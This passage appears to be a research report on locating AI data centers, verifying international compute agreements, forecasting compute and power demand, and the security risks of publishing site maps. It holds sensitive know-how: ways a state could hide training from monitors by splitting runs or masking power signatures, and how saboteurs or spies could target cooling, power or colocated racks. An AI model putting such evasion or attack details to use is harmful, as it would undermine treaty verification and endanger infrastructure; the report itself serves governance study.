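The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made a lower estimate for a world with much stricter controls. Its *Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a hypothetical agreement between the US and China to put AI chips under joint supervision. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% interval) of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that both governments act competently and that China starts a year before the agreement. This range is equivalent to roughly 47,000 to 660,000 of today's 47 million H100e.

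Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the same work more optimistically, as an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The reasoning is that most chips are in giant data centers, which are hard to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia would lead investigators to the rest. The blog's author wrote part of *Plan A*, so the post isn't an independent check.

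Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips already smuggled to China is about 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The two figures measure different things, but comparing them shows how much the lower estimate depends on controls that don't exist yet. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

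### When a state is hiding the site

There is little public evidence about deliberately hidden data centers, partly because a successfully hidden one wouldn't be public. Nuclear weapons offer a comparison. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, an outside researcher discovered a 1,000 km² missile training area in China where inflatable domes covered new silos. The domes protected the silos from the weather and hid them from satellites, but they were so distinctive that researchers used them to find three more silo fields within a month.

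That case shows that outsiders with commercial images can find something a powerful state would rather hide. It is weaker evidence that they could find a data center of moderate size, because the training area was about 500,000 times as large as the 2,000 m² building that could hold 10,000 H100e, and researchers can report only the sites they found.

An undisclosed site would also leave fewer of the written leads that trackers use to find most commercial sites. ChinaTalk writes that military AI use in China "leaves essentially no public trace". Its estimate includes 45,000 H100e for government surveillance, military-related and industrial uses combined, the figure it was least confident in. If even half of that were at one undisclosed site, the site would fall within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out.

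Governments have sources that independent trackers lack, including informants, whistleblowers and spy satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten say the true limit depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining these sources, which is hard to judge from public information. They add that researchers have barely studied concealment, so the range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e is very uncertain. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centers and finds none of them foolproof.

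Whether a hidden site of that size would matter depends on what an agreement forbids. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, compares several proposed agreements. One would ban training runs above 10^25 operations, a total that 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would reach in about 29 days. Two others set the limit at 10^27, which would take the same site about eight years and a site ten times as large about ten months.

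Some rules would require inspectors to find much smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may need to monitor relatively small sites. A 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers and give off no more heat than ordinary office equipment could.

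## What does knowing the sites contribute to monitoring what is done with AI compute?

Knowing where AI data centers are helps a government or an international inspector decide where to look, but it doesn't show what the chips are doing. Compute monitors try to establish who holds large numbers of AI chips and whether anyone is using them for training runs that a law or treaty restricts. Outside trackers can answer part of the first question, but to answer the second, a monitor needs either access to the equipment or information from people who know how the owner uses it.

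### What a monitor would have to check

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that regulators can govern AI more easily through chips than through data or algorithms, which are much easier to copy and share. Large AI projects need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to miss. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making the chips.

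Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe how an agreement could work. Companies and governments would confidentially declare the large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. A verifier would then make four checks:

1. The declared work really happened as described.
2. That work follows the rules.
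3. The declared chips did no large amount of undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared group of chips.

A map of sites directly helps with only part of the fourth check, because someone could keep undeclared chips inside a known data center. The other three checks matter just as much. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator would try to get past whichever check was least likely to catch them, so even a complete map would be of little use if nobody could check what happened at those sites.

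Colossus 2 shows how little a location reveals about use. If all its chips worked on a single training run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach the proposed limit of 10^25 operations in less than five hours:

10^25 ÷ (1,475,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 17,100 seconds

The company could go back to serving customers the same day, and the building would look the same from above throughout. Reaching a limit of 10^27 operations would take about 20 days, still less than the gap between many of the satellite images that trackers buy.

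### What each method can show

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, listed in the first six rows of the table below. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks without the other layers, sometimes with help from related methods. The last three rows are among the 15 methods they consider supplementary, because these can't complete any of the checks or because a determined violator could get around them.

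| Method | What it could show | Does it need the owner's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Which code and data the chips ran | Yes |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Yes |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Not strictly, but they work better with it |
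| Staff interviews | Violations, for example through inconsistent answers | Yes |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | No |
| Satellite images and public information | Buildings, construction and outdoor equipment | No |
| Supplier records | Who bought specialised equipment | No, but suppliers must share them |
| Inspections | Which chips are in the building | Yes |

The methods that rely on people could start soonest, though it is unclear how well they would work. One reason they might work is that large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Both lists probably leave out many others, such as data center staff. But as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people may be able to notice a violation.

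The technical methods could reveal more, but they need years of development. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand a capable government. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers could avoid this problem by adding recording devices and sensors to existing chips, although the most thorough recording devices would require changes to the surrounding hardware.

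Satellite images are most useful when combined with inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A map of the sites would help inspectors use their limited time well, and might show them which declarations to question.

Suppose an owner declares 100,000 H100e at a site where satellite images suggest 160 MW of IT power. If the site were full of GB200s, it would hold about 194,000 H100e, and the declaration would look too low. It would still look too low if the power estimate were too high by a factor of 1.4, since the site would then hold 138,000. But if the site were full of older H100s, it would hold about 110,000, which is consistent with the declaration given the margin of error. An inspector can check which chips are installed, which satellite images don't show.

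Even inspectors might not be able to tell what a data center's chips had been used for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors could assess the data center's size, but would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect an unauthorised training run.

### Should monitors track chips or data centers?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that monitors should concentrate on chips, partly because a large training run doesn't have to take place at one large site. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centers, and researchers are reducing how much data the sites need to exchange. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to break an agreement could afford to split a run this way even if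 it cost 30% more.

Sites can also get smaller as technology improves. Chips' performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold a year. Together, these trends would reduce the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. A training run that takes 100 MW now would take about 21 MW next year and 4 MW the year after, which is below the 10 MW at which the one published satellite test stopped finding sites.

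Most data centers also aren't relevant to monitoring AI compute. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized or large data center would often find no AI chips, and some governments would refuse to let them into buildings that run classified networks.

Chips are also easier to track from manufacture because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip before it ships.

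This works well for future chips, but hardware equivalent to perhaps 47 million H100s already exists, and somebody has to find out where it is. Scher and Thiergart's own plan begins with owners reporting their chips and inspectors visiting the data centers to count the chips and install cameras, so it needs a list of sites from the first day.

The existing chips would become less important. If the world total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. But better algorithms would let the owner of any hidden chips do more with them.

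Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement should monitor both chips and data centers, and that monitoring data centers alone may be enough for a government regulating its own companies. Most proposals draw on both approaches. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, seven include a registry of chip locations, and six of those also include satellite surveillance.

Near-term plans for checking exported chips also depend on knowing the sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspecting data centers by video, having an auditor direct a live walkthrough, and asking buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. An auditor needs an address for the video inspection and the walkthrough, and the buyer's name to request chips. Malaysia's trade minister had to ask Washington who was importing Nvidia chips, and would have had trouble starting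 any of these checks without that information.

A public map might add little to a treaty that worked well, because it is most complete for the sites that owners would find hardest to leave out of their declarations. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), monitors under an agreement would very likely know about the large clusters, but violators might use small secret ones. Until such an agreement exists, a public map may be the only list of sites that a foreign government or an independent researcher can consult.

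### Can a power meter detect training?

Several research groups are working on devices that would monitor known sites. One is a meter that looks for signs of training in a data center's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) reports that, in simulations, the meter could detect at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

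The method relies on a regular cycle in a site's power use during a large training run. Thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, typically about once a second, and they draw more power while computing than while exchanging. Chips answering users' requests have no such shared cycle.

The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so it is hard to find with a simple test. Kimpson and colleagues split five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. Their program measures how strongly the power varies at different frequencies in each frame, then looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one frame to the next. With a moderate amount of drift, this method detected every simulated run, while a test for a fixed frequency detected 23%.

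The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second hurt detection just as much, because it smooths out a cycle that lasts about a second.

An outside tracker has no such meter. The verifier must install and own it, protect it from tampering, and calibrate it with readings from periods when the site is known not to be training. Epoch AI estimates power capacity from equipment that looks the same whether or not the site is training. Thermal images don't show second-to-second changes in power use, and a utility's monthly electricity figures average them out.

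Trackers could still help with installing meters, because a verifier could use images of substations and gas turbines to count the power sources that need one.

The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute period, so a site that never trained would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a method that combines a whole day's results and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, testing 99 sites daily would produce roughly one false alarm every ten days. Operators can partly disguise the rhythm, but in the experiments the most effective disguises made training much more expensive.

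The results are promising, but nobody has yet tested the method at a real data center. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the model of ordinary use themselves. The meter detects a regular cycle, so repetitive work other than training could set it off. It also can't tell a permitted small training run from a prohibited large one.

Evidence from real hardware comes from measurements taken close to the chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a current probe at the GPU that took 10 million readings a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for AI models they hadn't used to develop the method. A verifier would need access to the servers to do the same.

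Measuring how much computing a site has done is harder than detecting training. The same three researchers studied this in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The basic relationship is simple:

Energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The energy per operation varies with the number format and the data, so the same electricity use can correspond to very different amounts of computing. In a calculation based on measurements of Nvidia's A100, an older chip, a power meter alone might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because it is measured against the declared number format, and chips are faster in some formats than in others. If the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% in the best case.

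Even 5.9% of the computing is a lot at the largest sites. At Colossus 2, it would be about 87,000 H100e, and *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of that size. A verifier could therefore overlook as much computing at one well-known data center as a secret one would contain.

Devices at known sites also can't help monitor undeclared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, puts undeclared compute outside its scope.

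### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has its own team of satellite image analysts. The Federation of American Scientists sees this as a model for AI agreements. The IAEA uses images to check what countries have told it and to plan inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Independent researchers also use satellite images. The Open Nuclear Network used commercial images to find signs of new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

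The comparison works well for deciding where to inspect. If a satellite image shows a large undeclared building with data-center cooling equipment, inspectors have a reason to ask for a visit. A refusal would also be informative, since nuclear verifiers can presume that a country that won't cooperate is breaking the rules.

The comparison with nuclear monitoring works less well for interpreting images. Tunnelling at a nuclear test site is suspicious in itself, but a new data center usually isn't. The IAEA can also compare its images with countries' declarations, while trackers of AI data centers have only company announcements and permits, which weren't written to be checked against images.

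Nuclear and AI inspections differ most in what inspectors can find on site. The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material as it moves through declared facilities, and takes environmental samples that can reveal traces of it. A training run leaves no such traces. Its product is a file, which the owner can copy or move to another building, so inspectors who arrive a week late may find only the same chips doing permitted work. Much of the research is therefore about logs and sensors that would record the work as it happens.

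One nuclear inspection practice would transfer to data centers fairly easily. IAEA inspectors visit facilities during construction to make sure they match the declared design and have no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers, to check that there is no space for undeclared chips. Inspectors would need to know about a site while it was still under construction, the stage that satellite images show best. Siting secrecy like that in Mason County needn't prevent this, because a government that joined an agreement could require the company to declare the site before construction began.

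## How does secrecy affect forecasts of AI compute and electricity demand?

Secrecy does little harm to forecasts of the world's total AI compute, because chip sales are a good enough guide to the total. It does more harm to forecasts for a single company, region or power grid. These forecasts depend on opening dates, which companies often don't publish, and on requests for power, which may include several for the same project.

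### Two ways to forecast compute

A sales-based forecast takes the chips sold so far and extends the trend:

Future total = current total × (annual growth)^years

If the world has about 47 million H100 equivalents (H100e) now and the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 118 million in December 2027, or 94 million if growth slows to twofold. This forecast requires knowing what the chipmakers have sold and judging whether cloud companies will keep increasing their spending. Listed companies report revenue and investment to shareholders even when they hide their building sites, so siting secrecy hardly affects this method.

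A site-based forecast adds up buildings instead:

Capacity on a given day = combined capacity of all buildings that will have opened by then

Forecasting from individual sites requires a full list of them, with each building's capacity, chips and opening date, and a company can withhold any of these. The list is also less complete for later years. The land for some buildings that will open in 2029 has not been cleared yet. Epoch AI leaves out planned sites until construction has started, so most of its forecasts reach only two to three years ahead.

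Epoch AI has compared a list of sites with the trend in the power of the largest data center, which has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024. It expects five more records through 2028. The two due by early 2027 roughly follow the trend, but the three due in 2028 have only about half the power that the trend would give. Construction may be slowing, or the sites that will set the 2028 records may not be on the list yet. Epoch AI believes it knows most of the record-holders, but it calls the evidence for a slowdown weak at most.

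That list has already led to one underestimate. In September 2026, it implied that the record for IT power at a single data center would be 1,037 MW from October until February 2027. But by the end of November, Colossus 2 had an estimated 1,246 MW, about a fifth more.

The growth of a site list also does not show how fast the world's compute is growing. The computing capacity of Epoch AI's known sites roughly doubled in the five months to the end of March 2026, but much of the increase came from Epoch AI finding more sites.

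### How to date a building that doesn't exist yet

Amazon, Meta, the developer Vantage and the Stargate project don't share their timelines, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Trackers therefore estimate a future building's timeline by comparing the building with a similar one that is further along.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* forecasts the opening date, power and computing capacity of 14 buildings that Amazon plans to add to its Indiana campus. Earlier buildings there took 22 months to go from visible foundations to operation. Epoch AI dates the new foundations to May 2026, so it expects the buildings to open in March 2028. It takes its power estimate from a May 2026 air permit application and bases its estimate of computing capacity on Amazon's Trainium3 chips. The method is sensible, but it is easy to make small errors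 with it. The same page describes the land as still bare on 3 June, with no foundations visible, in which case March 2028 is probably a little early.

If a building already has a roof, Epoch AI allows 150 days by default for fitting it out, and longer if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet. If there is only cleared land, the best guide is how long earlier sites took. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to one gigawatt.

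GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a wide range around that median, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The low end relied on xAI's plan to build Colossus 2 in 12 months, but Epoch AI's later dates imply that the site took 13 to 16 months. For someone who knew only that a company had started clearing land, the earliest and latest plausible dates would be about two and a half years apart. At the current pace, the world's AI compute grows about tenfold in that time.

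### What a six-month error does

Epoch AI expects its estimates of when data centers open to be within six months of the true date 80% of the time, or within three months for record-setting sites, which it has researched more. These margins are probably too narrow for forecasts, since Epoch AI warns that future dates are less certain than past ones.

The effect on a forecast depends on how fast compute is growing:

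Factor = 2^(error in months ÷ doubling time in months)

With compute doubling every nine months, a six-month error in timing changes the compute estimate for a given day by a factor of 2^(6/9), or about 1.6, and a three-month error changes it by a factor of 1.26. The six-month error is larger than the margin of error that Epoch AI allows for a site's power, which is a factor of 1.4.

Errors in opening dates, like errors in power, mostly cancel in a world total unless the dates are all too early or all too late. A forecast for a single building can miss by the building's entire capacity, because on a given day it is either open or not.

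### Did earlier forecasts come true?

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would each reach one gigawatt of facility power. The table compares those dates with Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power, converted to facility power using a peak PUE of 1.2 for the Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites and 1.4 for the other two.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimates of facility power | Result |
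|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,090 MW in late March | About two months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 690 MW in early April, 1,320 MW in mid-June | Two to four months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | 760 MW at the end of November | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 810 MW at the end of November | Not reached |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 870 MW in September, 1,150 MW in November | Two to four months late |

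None of the five was early. The sample is small, and Epoch AI is evaluating its own work, partly with dates based on rules of thumb. But errors in the same direction don't cancel out when added together.

Estimates also change for reasons other than lateness. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 it removed several buildings from its entry for Prometheus after an industry expert said it had misidentified them as AI buildings. In the same month, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running at Abilene, and Epoch AI moved its date for reaching 600 MW there from 1 April to late May. After reviewing the state of the last two buildings, it also moved their expected opening from July to November.

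SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, published a larger check in *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*. In September 2025 its partner IIR Energy listed 168 data center projects, with a total of 11 gigawatts, as due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts of that opened on time. Yet about 10 gigawatts opened in all, because projects that weren't on the list contributed another 5.3. (The parts add up to slightly more than the total, which SynMax doesn't explain.)

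Anyone who relied on the list would have been nearly right about total capacity but wrong about which projects would supply half of it. The projects missing from the list are the more worrying part of that error. Few large data centers go from bare ground to operation in under ten months, so companies must have been building most of the missing projects when the list was compiled.

SynMax uses the test to advertise its own forecasts. The test's clearest result is that images can show when a reported opening date is impossible to meet. In 12 cases, the reported date was earlier than SynMax thought construction could finish, and 11 of those projects missed their dates.

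### The argument over delays in 2026

*Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centers due in 2026, with 16 gigawatts of demand, and expected 30% to 50% of them to be late. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A later Financial Times study using SynMax's satellite data estimated that about 40% of projects due in 2026 were at risk of missing their dates by more than three months. The companies denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

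Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They argue that the delays cluster among speculative projects by inexperienced developers, and that careless trackers make the delays look worse. For example, some public estimates count all 1,200 MW of a Texas project called Cloudburst as due in 2026, when the developer had promised 50 MW. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of the capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months.

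A forecast can stay the same and still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis published this halfway through the year. But SynMax's figures suggest how both sides could be right, since half the capacity on a list can be delayed while the total hardly changes.

Forecasts disagree much more about individual sites. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver its Stargate campus in New Mexico to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029, because the gas pipeline has run into trouble with regulators. In its November ranking, Epoch AI projects that the whole site will be finished in 2028, at 1,750 MW. Much of the evidence is in public filings, but outsiders first had to connect Oracle to Acoma, which applied for the air permit, and to Green Chile Ventures, the gas customer.

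### The pause at Fairwater

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin shows that some dates are uncertain even to the owner. In January 2025 Microsoft paused early work on the second phase. WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project* reports that the company was evaluating "scope and recent changes in technology" and how they might affect the design. Microsoft restarted the work and then paused it again, and Urban Milwaukee could not get a reason from the company. In *Made in Wisconsin*, Microsoft later promised another $4 billion over three years for a second data center of similar size.

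In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would open in March 2026 and that the whole site would be running by September 2027. The first building opened in April, a month late. In May, satellite images showed that crews had regraded the second-phase land for a new design with nine buildings. In *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, Epoch AI assumes that these will take an average of two years to build, which moves completion to May 2028, eight months later than it first forecast.

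A lot depends on that assumption. The nine buildings account for 1,526 of the planned 2,263 MW and, because they should get newer chips, for about 3.6 million of the planned 4.5 million H100e. If they open on time, the site will have 4.5 million H100e in June 2028. If they all take six months longer, it will have 0.9 million. (Microsoft would more likely open them in stages, which would soften the jump.)

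More openness would have helped only a little in this case. The site was publicly known to be Microsoft's, and the company had confirmed the pause. Microsoft probably didn't know the opening date either while it was still redesigning the second phase.

The grid operator's plans were even further off than the early forecasts. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, was planning for 1,480 MW of demand from Microsoft at Mount Pleasant in 2026. Epoch AI estimates the building now open at 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 MW for the whole facility, which is less than a third of MISO's figure.

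### One project, several utilities

Utilities and grid operators must plan years ahead, so they pay close attention to requests for power. A company that doesn't know where it will get power first has good reason to ask in several places. Latitude Media reports that developers often announce many projects at once and see which can get through local rules and secure electricity fastest.

Suppose a company wants one 500 MW data center and asks three utilities for power, each time under a different code name or shell company. If each utility adds 500 MW to its forecast, anyone who adds up the forecasts gets 1,500 MW. Without names to compare, they can't tell that 1,000 MW of this is duplicated. When a Kentucky utility reported in 2025 that an unnamed customer wanted 2,200 MW, outsiders had no way to check whether the same customer was also asking in Ohio or Indiana.

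In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 gigawatts. Data centers accounted for over 87% of the requested power, or about 357 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 of those 357 gigawatts as "phantom" demand, which would leave about one gigawatt in eight. They put the national queue at more than a terawatt, about 50 times the combined facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database.

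Phantom demand includes both duplicate requests and requests for projects that have no land, money or customer and would never be built. There seems to be no public count of duplicates alone, partly because counting them would require matching the real customers behind requests to many different utilities, and siting secrecy hides who those customers are.

Grid operators and forecasters give less weight to power requests that look less serious. Under Texas Senate Bill 6, a large customer has to document that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept cuts to its power in some circumstances. Speculative filings slowed afterward, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The fee may deter a developer with no funding, but it wouldn't stop a company planning to spend $38 billion on a gigawatt of IT power from filing twice. SemiAnalysis starts to take a project seriously once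 the project has at least two of the following: land, a source of power and permits.

Aurora Energy Research groups planned data-center capacity by the companies' track records. Of the 277 gigawatts it follows, 145 belong to companies that have never run a data center, 51 to companies whose plans are at least ten times their existing capacity, and 81 to more proven operators, according to Data Center Richness. A forecaster who counted only the more proven operators' plans would expect less than a third of the total.

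Excluding projects from little-known developers would be too strict, and secrecy makes it hard to know by how much. Such a developer can have a very solid customer. Crusoe and Lancium both came from cryptocurrency, and their Abilene campus now has computing capacity equivalent to about a million H100s for OpenAI. If an NDA had hidden OpenAI's name, the project would have looked like any other newcomer's plan. The audit of Texas projects covers who owns each one, so it might expose some duplicates within the state, but it would not reveal a second request for the same project in Oklahoma.

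### How much of the range is missing data?

Official projections of data-center electricity demand span wide ranges. In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, projected that data centers of all kinds would use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity in 2028.

Some of the uncertainty in forecasts like this comes from facts that companies already know, such as how much of its capacity each site uses. AI data centers draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database could use from 107 to 143 terawatt-hours a year. Outsiders often don't know how efficient the cooling is either. If they know only a site's IT power, and its peak PUE could be 1.2 or 1.4, the two unknowns together can change their estimate of its electricity use by a factor of about 1.6. Companies could remove this uncertainty by publishing their meter readings.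 The proposed federal survey would reduce it for national totals, but only for past years.

Disclosure can't remove uncertainty about future demand. Nobody knows how much computing AI companies will want or be able to pay for in 2028. Plans change even after construction starts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user.

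Small differences in growth soon affect forecasts more than missing data does. Epoch AI found that the power of the largest site has grown 2.3-fold a year, but that planned sites imply only 1.5-fold. These rates describe the largest site, not the whole country, but if total AI power demand grew at one rate or the other, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 2.4 after two. On these numbers, missing data would be the larger source of error for about the first year, and uncertainty about future demand would be larger after that. By this reasoning, most of the spread in a 2024 projection for 2028 would remain even if companies published everything they knew.

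### When sales and spending data are enough

A list of known data centers adds little to estimates of the world total based on chip sales. To estimate that total from the list, a forecaster has to divide the sites' combined capacity by the share of the world total they cover. Epoch AI calculates that share from chip sales, so the result is still a sales-based estimate, but with extra errors.

Spending is a useful check on estimates of how much power this compute will need. At about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $380 billion of investment in AI data centers would pay for roughly 10 gigawatts, wherever companies build them. Forecasters can therefore use sales and spending to estimate how much AI compute the world is likely to have next year, how fast the total is growing and roughly how much electricity it will need.

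Forecasters can't tell from chip sales which grid will have to supply the electricity. An accurate national forecast is therefore little help to a utility in Ohio deciding whether to build a power plant for a customer that may choose Indiana. Chip sales also don't show how large the largest site will be or which AI developer will use it.

Estimates based on chip sales can also overstate how much compute is operating worldwide if data-center construction falls behind chip deliveries. Epoch AI assumes that owners install chips about three months after buying them. If construction delays stretched that lag to nine months, operating compute would be about 37% lower than estimates based on sales. The first sign would probably be buildings that look finished but have no chillers on the roof.

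## Does publishing the locations create a security risk?

Publishing the address of a large AI data center probably gives a hostile state little information that it couldn't find itself. It could help weaker attackers more, because a public list saves them the work of finding and ranking targets. A building's internal layout is more sensitive than its address, and the name of the developer whose models run there can be too.

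### The case for withholding

The five largest known sites hold about 4.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e), roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. Trackers' annotated satellite images show where a site's substation and cooling plant are. The chips can't run without power and cooling, so a saboteur could stop them without getting into the building.

Another concern is that publishing locations could help spies steal AI models. A trained model is stored mainly as weights, the numbers it learned during training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) argues that a spy could reach them through colocation, in which several companies rent racks in the same building. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers worldwide and about a fifth of computing capacity. Local contractors constantly swap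 servers in these buildings, and one with regular access could plant a spying device or replace a part with an altered one. Flaws in shared software can also let one tenant see into another's systems. A spy who knows which building a developer uses knows where to rent a rack or whom to bribe.

Shah and Feldman give no example of anyone stealing a model this way. Neighbouring tenants probably also pose less risk at the biggest AI campuses, where one company usually owns all the chips, than in smaller rented buildings abroad.

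Part of Shah and Feldman's argument favours more disclosure, at least among tenants. They think companies handling frontier AI should at least know who their neighbours are. Landlords rarely advertise who else is in a building, so an American developer may not know that it shares one with a Chinese company. Shah and Feldman also mention a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. US officials shut it down in 2024, which they could hardly have done without knowing who owned it.

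### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Military attacks on data centers have already happened. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region, and that the Uptime Institute called them the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

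In September, AWS said it still could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. The strikes also disrupted the power supply, and firefighting caused water damage.

These were general cloud sites that Amazon had opened in 2019 and 2022, and the outages disrupted services such as banking and food delivery. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. The military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but it is unclear whether any of that work ran in the Gulf.

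Iran therefore seems to have chosen the sites because of their owner and its customers. Amazon's presence in both countries had been public for years, so secrecy could have hidden little more than the exact addresses. It is also unclear how Iran found those addresses.

### Do hostile states need published maps?

Iran has satellite images of its own. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports no evidence that Iranian forces used images from any US company, and several news outlets have reported that Iran received targeting data from Russia and images from China. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because US officials might keep such evidence secret. If a heavily sanctioned country could get usable images during a war, China and Russia can too.

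Withholding American images hurt American readers more than it hurt Iran, which could see the damage to US bases in the region without them. When the Washington Post counted that damage, it worked from 128 images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. Reporters checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 (Kelevitch 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). One of the reporters told CJR that his team would normally have used recent images from US companies.

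Some governments were in a similar position. Kelevitch argues that Saudi Arabia, whose own imaging satellites date from 2018, discovered during the war that others could cut off the images it relied on. The UAE was better placed because it had five radar satellites that can show details as small as 25 cm, but they did not enter full operation until June. Governments can send inspectors to data centers at home but need images to check those in neighbouring countries.

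This reply is incomplete because a picture of a building does not show what the building is. Trackers add the owner, capacity and probable user, but they work mostly from public documents and cheap images. An intelligence service could repeat that work with better sources, so a published map would mainly save it time.

### Attackers without satellites

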